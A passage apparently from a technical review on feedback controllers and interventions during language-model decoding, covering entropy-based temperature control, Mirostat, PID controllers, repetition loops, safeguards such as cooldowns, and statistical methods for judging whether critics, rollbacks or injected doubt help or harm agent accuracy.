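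The method needs hidden states and gradients, so it runs only on open-weight models. Mu and colleagues measured its overhead with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 MATH500 problems:

| Method | Time | Tokens | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1,025 s | 72,000 | 15.7 GB |
| SRGen | 1,198 s | 80,000 | 17.8 GB |
| Self-Refine | 2,316 s | 156,000 | 18.7 GB |

SRGen took 17% longer than plain generation, and Self-Refine took more than twice as long. But these solutions averaged only about 700 tokens, while reasoning models in the AIME tests could generate up to 32,768. Each correction recomputes predictions for all the earlier text, so later corrections take longer, and a long trace will usually contain more spikes in uncertainty. The relative overhead on AIME could therefore be well above 17%.

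None of the comparisons holds compute equal. Mu and colleagues compared majority votes over the same number of answers on AMC and MATH500, and SRGen stayed ahead as that number grew. But SRGen took 17% more time per answer, so plain sampling could have drawn seven answers in the time SRGen took to draw six. Mu and colleagues also counted how often at least one of several answers was right, and there plain sampling gradually caught up. SRGen seems to make the model more likely to reach solutions it could already find, much as "wait" did in SelfStepConf. Drawing more answers is another way to reach those solutions.

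## Keeping the controller from reacting to its own effects

A controller's actions can change the signal it reads next through two feedback loops. First, if the controller computes entropy after applying the temperature, raising the temperature also raises the measured entropy. Computing entropy before applying the temperature breaks this loop. Second, sampled and inserted tokens enter the context and affect the model's later confidence. Changing how the controller measures confidence cannot remove this effect, because the model is continuing a different text.

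### When temperature changes its own signal

For fixed logits, entropy rises with temperature. In the three-token example, it rose from 0.83 to 0.97 nats when the temperature went from 1 to 1.5. If a controller raises the temperature whenever entropy is too high, and it computes entropy from the temperature-scaled probabilities, each increase in temperature raises the measured entropy and triggers another increase.

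Kiruluta (2026), in *Entropic-Time Inference*, prints a rule with this flaw. It is meant to hold entropy near a target $H^*$:

$$T_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(T_t\, e^{\eta (H_t - H^*)},\ T_{\min},\ T_{\max}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment, and the clip keeps the temperature between two limits. The paper computes $H_t$ after scaling and describes the rule as pushing high-entropy text towards commitment, but the formula raises the temperature when entropy is above the target. Let $T^*$ be the temperature that gives the target entropy. With fixed logits, each update multiplies a small distance from $T^*$ by about

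$$1 + \eta\, T^* \frac{dH}{dT}$$

This is greater than 1, so the temperature moves away from $T^*$. The paper's stability proof has a minus sign there, which would be right if the exponent in the update were also negative. The difference shows up quickly in the three-token example with $\eta = 1$, a target of 0.83 and a starting temperature of 1.1:

| Update | Temperature, rule as printed | Temperature, exponent's sign reversed |
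|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.01 |

Kiruluta reports that the rule reduced the variance of entropy by 15% to 20%, so the software may have used the right sign. Even with the right sign, the rule would raise the temperature throughout a run of confident tokens, such as the digits of a calculation, where extra randomness does the most harm.

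As with fixed thresholds, the solution is to compute entropy at temperature 1. The controller also needs a formula that sets the temperature directly from the entropy, as EDT's does. Kiruluta's rule adjusts the previous temperature, and that adjustment would no longer affect the measured entropy. If entropy stayed above the target, the temperature would keep moving in the same direction until it hit a limit.

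### Target, gain and delay

Feedback control compares a measurement with a target and makes an adjustment that depends on the difference, called the error. The gain determines how large the adjustment is for a given error. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) applies feedback control to text generation. Its sampler controls a token's negative log-probability, which the paper calls surprise and measures in bits.

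The simpler of their two main versions has a target $\tau$ and a cutoff $\mu$, which starts at $2\tau$. For each token, the sampler discards candidates with a surprise above $\mu$, draws a token $X$ from the rest, and updates the cutoff:

$$e = -\log_2 p(X) - \tau, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta\, e$$

With a target of 3 bits, the cutoff starts at 6 bits and excludes tokens with a probability below 1/64. If the sampler draws a token with a probability of 1/32, its surprise is 5 bits and the error is 2. With a gain $\eta$ of 0.1, the cutoff falls to 5.8, which restricts the next choice to slightly more probable tokens. A token with a probability of 1/2 would instead raise the cutoff to 6.2. The formula uses the model's original probability, before the sampler discards any candidates, so the cutoff affects which tokens can be drawn but not their measured surprise.

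A controller overshoots when its gain is too high, and a delay makes the overshoot worse. In the table below, each adjustment removes a share $k$ of the measured error. In the delayed columns, the measurement is one step old.

| Step | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1.5$ | $k = 0.5$, delayed | $k = 1.5$, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
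| 3 | 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 3.63 |

In this simple model, the error dies out if $k$ is below 2 with no delay, below 1 with a delay of one step, and below about 0.15 with a delay of ten. A controller that averages entropy over many tokens or waits for the end of a sentence has such a delay, so it needs to make smaller corrections.

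Basu and colleagues wanted to control the average surprise over all the text so far, but when their controller used that average instead of the latest token's surprise, it controlled both surprise and repetition poorly. They attribute this to the average being too smooth to reflect the current state of the text. After 500 tokens, a new token's surprise moves the average by only about 1/500 of the difference between them.

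On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the normal version of Mirostat reached its target level of surprise within a few tokens and stayed there. With strict fixed cutoffs, surprise fell as the text grew longer and the model began to repeat itself, while with loose ones, surprise rose and the text became incoherent.

In a test with 43 people, text with a target surprise of 3 received the best ratings for fluency, coherence and quality. But holding surprise at a chosen level evidently doesn't make the content true, because in that text the mathematician Claude Shannon's code appears on the Internet in 1943.

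### Text that changes later confidence

Feedback through the context can raise or lower confidence. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the case in which a model repeats itself and becomes more confident with each repetition. They ran open reasoning models on AIME problems and counted a trace as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model looped in 76% of traces, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%.

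Part of their explanation is that a model may recognise an easy but useless step, such as restating a fact, more readily than the right next step. Suppose 30% of the training examples restate the fact and 70% take the right step, but the model can't distinguish the right step from four others. It then splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each a probability of 14%, and greedy decoding picks the restatement at 30%. Each repetition in the context makes the next one more likely.

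A controller that lowers the temperature when the model is confident can strengthen a repetition loop. Repetition lowers entropy, the controller responds by lowering the temperature, and the model becomes even less likely to stop repeating itself. Measuring entropy at temperature 1 doesn't help, because the repeated text has changed the logits. A trigger based on high entropy wouldn't fire during the loop, so a controller should check for repeated sequences separately.

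Raising the temperature made loops rarer, but the smaller models still wrote much longer traces than their teacher, QwQ-32B. In one case, Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher a smaller model's trace, cut off just before its final loop, and the teacher made substantial progress even with greedy decoding. This suggests that outside help can work where changing the temperature may not.

Mistakes in the context can also cause more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that Gemma 3 12B could sustain a task for longer when it saw only its most recent turns, and therefore fewer of its past errors. Removing older turns suits only tasks in which old steps no longer matter. Prompting models to check their work did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), earlier work on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters found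 that thinking mode removes the effect, so past errors may matter less for reasoning models.

Inserted text can itself set off the trigger again. *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (2026) describes a controller that has a larger model write part of a smaller model's answer. If confidence is still low when the smaller model resumes, the controller immediately calls the larger one again. An early rollback can also lead to repeated interventions.

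### Entropic Online Sampling

Mirostat corrects its cutoff after every token. Sima, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Online Temperature Sampling*, instead set a budget for the whole text. To avoid repetition, they want the sampling distributions $q_t$ to have as much total entropy as possible. To keep the text plausible, they limit its average surprise under the model's original distributions $p_t$, in nats:

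$$\max \sum_{t=1}^{n} H(q_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{w} q_t(w) \ln p_t(w) \le \gamma$$

If the sampler knew all $n$ distributions in advance, the best solution would be a single fixed temperature. Since it doesn't, their algorithm, Entropic Online Sampling (EOS), solves the problem again at each token for the text so far. It finds the one temperature $T_t$ that would have used up the budget exactly over the first $t$ distributions:

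$$-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{w} q_i(w) \ln p_i(w) = \gamma t, \qquad q_i(w) \propto p_i(w)^{1/T_t}$$

EOS then draws the next token at that temperature. At temperature 1, a token's expected surprise equals its entropy, so EOS sets the temperature above 1 when the model's average entropy so far is below $\gamma$. If every token had the three-token distribution, with an entropy of 0.83, a budget of 0.9 would give a temperature of about 1.18. Most tokens in a reasoning trace are near-certain, so the same budget would probably push the temperature well above 1, even for digits.

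The main theorem compares EOS with the best fixed temperature chosen in hindsight. EOS's loss of total entropy and its overshoot of the total budget are each at most a constant times $R \log n$, where the drift $R$ measures how unevenly that temperature would have used the budget over the text. If the distributions are independent draws from a fixed set, $R$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, so the loss per token shrinks as the text gets longer. If the uncertain tokens are bunched together, $R$ can grow in proportion to $n$, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

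The theorem concerns only entropy and plausibility, not correctness, so a wrong solution can satisfy the budget as easily as a right one. It also assumes that the sampled tokens do not affect later distributions, which rules out the loop through the context. An earlier draft, *Temperature Sampling is Entropy-Optimal* by Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues, treats the distributions as given because that effect is "unpredictable".

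In real generation, average surprise overshot the budget. Sima and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 1,024-token answers to 200 everyday questions, and average surprise was 1.01 with a budget of 0.9 and 1.53 with a budget of 1.3. Aiming 10% below the 0.9 budget lowered the average to 0.89, but the answers to 39% of prompts still exceeded the limit. EOS produced less repetition than a fixed temperature at the same average surprise, with 0.9% of 16-word blocks nearly repeating an earlier one, compared with 1.6%. The experiments did not measure whether the answers were right.

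### Feedback control on mathematics problems

The hobby project that replaced entropix's rules with continuous feedback measured accuracy on 200 MATH problems, using a four-bit version of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters and a limit of 4,096 tokens per problem. The controller steered entropy towards a target by adjusting min-p, either alone or together with the temperature.

It used PID control, a standard method that adds three corrections. The proportional term depends on the current error, the integral term on the accumulated past error, and the derivative term on how fast the error is changing. Two other versions also responded to the error's acceleration. Without a controller, the model solved 60% of the problems.

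| Target entropy | Settings adjusted | PID | PID with acceleration | PID with doubled acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Temperature and min-p | 54.5% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | Temperature and min-p | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |
| 0.1 | Min-p only | 60.5% | 63.5% | 53.0% |

The best result is 3.5 points above the baseline, or seven more problems solved. Treating the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

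$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200} + \frac{0.635 \times 0.365}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

The gain is therefore smaller than one standard error, 4.9 points. It also comes from the best of nine settings. If none of the nine had any effect and their scores were independent, the best score would still be about 65% on average. If all the runs used the same problems, comparing them problem by problem would be more precise, but the published totals don't allow this.

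All six runs that adjusted the temperature scored below the baseline. The developer attributes this to the temperature's effect on the entropy reading and advises against adjusting it. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it. At the target of 0.1, keeping the temperature fixed raised the score for two versions of the controller and lowered it for the third.

A later run gives better evidence of a small gain. The project's Manifund funding page, *cybernetic entropy controller*, reports that a controller that doesn't adjust temperature raised accuracy from 60.9% to 63.0% on 5,000 MATH problems. The standard error of that difference is about 1 point. The share of runs that hit the token limit fell from 28.2% to 25.3%, while accuracy among the other runs barely changed (82.7% and 82.3%). So the controller seems to help by letting more runs finish, and the gain might be smaller with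 a higher token limit.

The developer found that min-p, top-p and a repetition penalty were too weak to break a loop once it had started. The next experiments are meant to test each setting separately and to measure entropy at a fixed temperature while sampling at a different one. Until those experiments are done, a better fixed repetition penalty could explain the gain just as well as feedback.

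### Safeguards

Five simple safeguards limit the damage from both loops:

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cooldown, a minimum gap between interventions | The disturbance from one intervention triggers the next | The controller ignores new errors during the gap |
| Separate on and off thresholds | The controller switches back and forth when the signal hovers near one threshold | It takes longer to become ready again |
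| Cap on interventions | A slow cascade fills the trace with inserted text | Early false alarms can use up the allowance |
| Bounded temperature | Runaway heating produces nonsense, or runaway cooling produces repetition | The limits need tuning for each model |
| Fallback to ordinary decoding | Altered settings stay in force after the controller has stopped helping | The model gets no further help |

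*Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* combines a cooldown with a cap. A long cooldown has a drawback because it delays the next intervention, and the paper also finds that interventions influence the outcome less as the trace goes on. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), which edits hidden states, likewise finds that corrections work best when an error has just begun.

PID control needs a limit on its integral term as well. If an error lasts a long time, the accumulated correction can become so large that it continues after the error has gone. *Adaptive Activation Steering for Efficient LLM Reasoning via Closed-Loop PID Control* (Bharadwaj, 2025) includes such a limit in a controller that edits hidden states to suppress redundant reasoning. The controller also skips the first 80 tokens, caps its strength and ignores small errors. With the controller, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B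 solved 69 of 77 GSM8K problems, up from 66, and used 23% fewer tokens.

In the printed algorithm, that controller still has no way to reduce the strength after a redundant passage ends. The strength changes only when the redundancy score is well above its target, and then it always increases. A rule that lowers the strength when the score falls below a second threshold would fix this.

The following invented trace illustrates a cooldown. The controller inserts "Wait" after any sentence whose average entropy is above 1.0. We assume each insertion adds 0.6 to the entropy of the next sentence and 0.3 to the one after, because the model starts considering alternatives.

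| Sentence | Entropy without a controller | No cooldown | Two-sentence cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.1, inserts "Wait" | 1.1, inserts "Wait" |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.3, inserts "Wait" | 1.3, cooldown |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.5, inserts "Wait" | 0.9, cooldown |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.4, inserts "Wait" | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 1.3, inserts "Wait" | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.3, inserts "Wait" | 0.4 |

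The cooldown reduces the number of insertions after one uncertain sentence from six to one, preventing five that would respond to uncertainty the controller itself caused. The return to low entropy doesn't show that the model fixed anything.

A cooldown works only if it outlasts the rise in entropy caused by the insertion. If each insertion added 0.6 to the entropy of the next four sentences, sentence 6 would reach 1.1 just after the cooldown ended and trigger a second insertion. An off threshold of 0.7 would prevent this, because the controller would stay inactive until entropy fell below that level, at sentence 8.

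Developers should tune the trigger with the safeguards switched on. *Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh* (2026), which uses high entropy to decide when to refresh a model's stored context, partly does this. It replays each candidate threshold on recorded traces, with the same minimum gap of eight steps used in live runs, and counts how often the trigger would fire. But interventions don't change the recorded text, so the trigger may fire more or less often in live use. A final check on live runs would catch the difference.

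## Measuring whether intervention helps more than it harms

A controller can make a run succeed that would have failed, or make one fail that would have succeeded. A change in average accuracy shows only the net effect. To measure both, a developer can run the same tasks with and without the controller and compare the outcomes task by task.

### The break-even failure rate

The comparison sorts $N$ tasks into four groups:

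| | Fails with the controller | Succeeds with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | $A$ | $C$ (recoveries) |
| Succeeds without it | $B$ (disruptions) | $D$ |

The failure rate without the controller is $p = (A+C)/N$. The recovery rate $r = C/(A+C)$ and the disruption rate $d = B/(B+D)$ are the same as for second attempts, so the earlier formula for the change in accuracy becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{C-B}{N} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

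This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, applied this rule to a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Their agent, Qwen3-8B, failed 89% of the tasks on its own. With intervention, it recovered about 12% of the failures and lost about 56% of the successes. The threshold is

$$\frac{0.56}{0.12 + 0.56} \approx 82\%$$

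Since 89% is above the threshold, intervention should help by about $0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56$, or 4.5 points. The best version of the controller gained 4.7 points. It spoiled more than half of the agent's successes but still produced a net gain, because the agent had so few successes.

Intervention more easily lowers the accuracy of agents that already succeed often. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that, for an agent with failure rate $p$, the recovery rate must be more than $(1-p)/p$ times the disruption rate for intervention to raise accuracy. That factor is 3 for an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and 19 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. At 95%, a disruption rate above 5.3% lowers accuracy even if the controller repairs every failure.

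The rates of corrected and spoiled answers can also change a lot when the models swap roles. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a Mistral model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Llama supplied the solutions instead, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and spoiled 10 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

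Before-and-after totals aren't enough to calculate these rates. In an earlier experiment that Reitich reanalysed, GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. It may have changed 8 correct answers to wrong ones and fixed none of its 9 mistakes, or changed 17 to wrong ones and fixed all 9.

When $r$ and $d$ come from the same runs as $\Delta$, the formula is always true by arithmetic. A developer can use it to predict $\Delta$ only by applying rates from a pilot to new tasks.

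### An accurate critic that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was high, at 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, a controller either rolled back the agent's last action or let it stand and added a warning. The controller could intervene up to three times per run.

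The agents were Qwen3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. Besides ALFWorld, they worked on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several sources, and GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants. The last column gives the range over four versions of the controller. Each version used either rollback or a warning, and either recalibrated the critic's probabilities or left them unchanged. Most scores are averages of three runs.

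| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
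| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

None of the 24 combinations on HotPotQA and GAIA beat the agent alone. MiniMax-M2.1 lost 30 points on GAIA even with the best version. On ALFWorld, where the agents usually fail, 9 of the 12 combinations improved, but the largest gain was 2.8 points. The paper gives a p-value of 0.014 for that gain. If this p-value is uncorrected, like those in the paper's tables, it is slightly above the 0.0125 threshold set by the paper's correction for testing four versions.

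The AUROC of 0.94 probably overstates how well the critic predicted failure in use. It was calculated by pooling 1,372 samples from only 21 held-out tasks, so the critic could score well partly by recognising hard tasks. In one set of Qwen3-8B runs on HotPotQA, 78 of the 100 tasks received three or more interventions, although the agent alone solved 58 of the 100. At least 36 tasks that the agent could solve unaided therefore received three or more interventions. The experiment shows that a high offline AUROC does not guarantee a useful controller, but it provides less evidence about what a truly accurate predictor could do.

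Tuning the threshold didn't rescue the controller. The researchers tried six thresholds and several rules that ignore the critic's timing, using rollback with Qwen3-8B on HotPotQA:

| When the controller intervenes | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| Critic above 0.4 | 51% |
| Critic above 0.5 | 43% |
| Critic above 0.6 | 51% |
| Critic above 0.7 | 54% |
| Critic above 0.8 | 52% |
| Critic above 0.9 | 48% |
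| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |

No threshold scored as high as the baseline. Intervening at random moments, at the same rate, scored 49%, compared with 51% when the critic chose the moments. The ups and downs between thresholds look more like noise than a real pattern, since a single score on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points. The 0.6 threshold scored 51% here but averaged 54.7% in the main experiment.

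More elaborate feedback didn't reliably help either. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent model raised Qwen3-8B's success on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the baseline, and lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### Harm from early interventions

In every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues analysed, the agent alone had succeeded within its first two steps. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*. The agent immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic objected, so the agent began to search, and the search triggered another intervention. The agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA, intervention raised the share of runs that ended without an answer from 3.3% to 46.1%.

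The researchers recommend blocking interventions during the first two steps. This makes sense for questions that an agent can often answer immediately, but starting late can also remove the benefit of intervening. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B scored 4.3% when rollback was allowed only late in the run, compared with 6.9% to 7.9% without that restriction and 5.8% with no controller. Early interventions seem to account for both the harm on HotPotQA and the improvement on ALFWorld.

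Even perfect timing has a limited payoff. The researchers estimated the success rate if the controller rolled back only runs that would otherwise fail, and compared it with running the agent twice and always keeping the better result. The paper's text gives larger gains for the second option than its table, which has these figures for HotPotQA:

| Agent | Alone | Perfectly timed rollback | Better of two runs |
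|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Both columns assume perfect knowledge of which runs succeed, and real selection methods fall short of that.

The paper's recovery and disruption counts for GLM-4.7 don't match its success rates. Pooled across HotPotQA and GAIA, the paper counts 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions in 323 pairs. That would be a gain of 14 points, but GLM-4.7 never gained on either benchmark. The success rates in the tables above are safer evidence than the recovery and disruption rates the paper reports for each agent.

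### Why a pilot needs a second unmodified run

An agent run twice on the same tasks, with nothing changed, will usually solve a somewhat different set each time. So when one run without intervention is compared with one run with it, some of the tasks counted as recovered or disrupted will have changed by chance.

The size of this effect follows from the table above. Qwen3-8B solves 57% of HotPotQA tasks in one run, and two runs together solve 68%. Each run must then solve 11% of the tasks that the other misses. If a developer treated the second run as the "intervention", the apparent rates would be

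$$r_0 = \frac{0.68 - 0.57}{0.43} \approx 26\%, \qquad d_0 = \frac{0.68 - 0.57}{0.57} \approx 19\%$$

On the tasks where they were measured, these two rates cancel and correctly predict zero effect. On harder tasks, they can give the wrong answer. For tasks that the agent fails 80% of the time, they predict a gain of $0.80 \times 0.26 - 0.20 \times 0.19$, or 17 percentage points, from an intervention that does nothing.

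Chance rates of this size affect how to interpret the results of Vasudev and colleagues. In the set of Qwen3-8B runs for which they give a full count, the controller recovered 7 of 42 failures (17%) and disrupted 11 of 58 successes (19%). A plain rerun would be expected to recover about 11 failures and lose about 11 successes. The disruption count alone is therefore no evidence that the controller derailed any successful runs, although transcripts such as the *Roseanne* one suggest that it sometimes did. The clearer problem is that the controller recovered fewer failures than expected from a plain rerun.

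The same is true of perfectly timed rollback. It recovered 18% of Qwen3-8B's failures, while a fresh run recovered 26%. The figures are 16% and 23% for GLM-4.7, and 11% and 31% for MiniMax-M2.1. MiniMax-M2.1's loss of about 26 points with the actual controller is far too large to be due to chance.

*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rare published repeat of an unmodified agent. The paper's controller lets a cheap model, Jev, take the steps it is confident about and calls a stronger model for the rest. The comparison is the stronger model working alone, at temperature 0, on 100 simulated tasks:

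| Compared with the first unmodified run | Failures recovered | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Second unmodified run | 9 of 12 | 6 of 88 |
| Controller | 8 of 12 | 1 of 88 |

Compared with the repeat, the controller's only visible advantage is that it lost fewer successes, so the 67% recovery rate is less impressive than it would look alone. One repeat is not enough to establish how many losses are normal.

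Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove this variation, because small numerical differences between runs can still change a token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents built on three models ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. For each combination of model, agent software and temperature, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature 0 did not reliably narrow the spread. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". Only the second run solved the problem.

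How much results vary between runs depends on the tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight unmodified runs of a small coding agent on 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so only the other 35 varied between runs. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that web agents' overall scores can nearly match even when the runs disagree on many individual tasks. A developer therefore has to measure the chance rates on the tasks at hand.

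### Inserting doubt at known errors

Another way to separate an intervention's effect from luck is to sample several continuations from the same point, with and without the intervention. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, did this with four instruction-tuned models on grade-school and competition mathematics. After every step, the models had to state their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was right.

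Theron generated 15,200 solutions and kept the problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the first mistake in each solution and found errors in 2,017. In a validation test, it found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and wrongly reported an error in 3 of 100 sound ones.

The models' stated confidence barely reacted to their mistakes:

| Model | Average confidence in the solution at the first error | Errors with a drop of at least 10 points | AUROC at the same step number |
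|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 1.6% | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 8.7% | 0.561 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.500 |

Even for Llama, a trigger based on such drops would miss more than 90% of errors, and similar drops occurred on 4.1% of comparable sound steps. The step number alone, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, separated steps before the error from later ones better than stated confidence did.

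Theron also tested whether confidence rebounds unusually fast after a drop at an error, which would hide the mistake from a controller that checked a step later. He compared recovery after drops at errors with recovery after drops in sound solutions. He found no sign of a faster rebound, but 88 of the 117 drops came from Llama and none came from Phi-4, so the test provides little evidence about models other than Llama.

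For the intervention, Theron cut solutions just after the first wrong step and replaced both confidence figures with 95%, 50% or 10%. In another version, he kept the model's own figures. The model then wrote eight continuations for each version. He repeated the 95% and 10% versions on sound solutions, cut at similar points.

| Model | After an error: own figures | After an error: 95% | After an error: 10% | After a sound step: 95% | After a sound step: 10% |
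|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Each entry is the share of continuations that ended in the right answer. The first column shows how often the models recovered by chance, without intervention. In a simple before-and-after comparison, these recoveries would be counted as the controller's effect. For Qwen, they make up most of the 27.5%.

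A figure of 10% contains no information about what went wrong, but it increased recovery in every model. It also lowered success after sound steps in every model, so the models responded to doubt whether or not it was justified.

Theron repeated the experiment with an instruction to recheck earlier steps whenever confidence in the solution fell below 50%. With the confidence figure at 10%, recovery after errors rose to 38.0% for Qwen, 32.5% for Llama and 38.5% for Phi-4, but only to 9.4% for Mistral. Llama's success after sound steps dropped to 53.4% at the same figure.

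### Break-even precision

These results show how often a monitor must be right for its alarms to help. Let $\pi$ be the monitor's precision, $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ the gain in success when it flags a real error, and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ the loss when it flags a sound step. The average change per flagged run is

$$\pi\,\Delta_{\text{err}} - (1-\pi)\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}$$

which is positive only when

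$$\pi > \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}} + \Delta_{\text{clean}}}$$

For Llama, inserting 10% instead of 95% gained 10.2 points after errors and lost 13.0 after sound steps. The break-even precision is therefore

$$\frac{13.0}{10.2 + 13.0} \approx 56\%$$

At 70% precision, intervening would gain about 3 points per alarm on average, but at 30%, the precision of the example monitor described earlier, it would lose about 6. The formula has the same form as the one for the failure rate, except that with a trigger, the share of flagged runs that contain an error replaces the share of all runs that fail.

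| Model | Break-even precision | With the instruction to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | 21% |

The 21% figure for Phi-4 is the least certain because it is based on 18 sound solutions and the measured loss after sound steps was not statistically significant.

All these thresholds compare a 10% figure with a 95% figure, not with an untouched run. Writing 95% after a mistake is itself an intervention, and it made all four models slightly less likely to recover than their own figures did. If we measure the gain from the models' own figures instead, it shrinks from 10.2 to 7.4 points for Llama and from 3.7 to 1.8 for Mistral. With the losses unchanged, the break-even precision rises to 64% for Llama and 81% for Mistral. We can't correct the losses in the same way, because Theron didn't continue sound solutions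 with the models' own figures. The models also gave those figures only because the prompt required them, so none of the runs shows what the models would do without confidence tags.

The sentence "Wait, I think Step $k$ contains an error", with $k$ replaced by the number of the faulty step, worked better than a low figure under the ordinary instructions, raising recovery to 37.0% for Qwen, 35.2% for Llama, 13.3% for Mistral and 43.0% for Phi-4. Theron didn't test it after sound steps, so its break-even precision is unknown. Naming a specific step could easily do more damage when it is the wrong one.

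The formula also describes a single alarm at a known place, so it leaves out the false alarms that add up when a monitor checks every step.

### Separating the message from the interruption

Any inserted text may change how the model reasons afterward, whatever the text says. With greedy decoding, inserting text acts much like drawing a new random sample. A test needs to compare the intervention with a harmless substitute to show how much of the effect comes from the intervention's content.

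*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an intervention by splitting an agent's run into two branches from exactly the same state. The agent, Qwen3-14B in ALFWorld, had already received an outdated observation and acted on it. One branch continued, and the other sent a fresh query to the environment. In a control version, the agent made the query but did not see the result. When the query came four actions after the outdated observation, the version with a visible result rescued ten tasks and the control rescued eight of the same ten, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the information the query returned.

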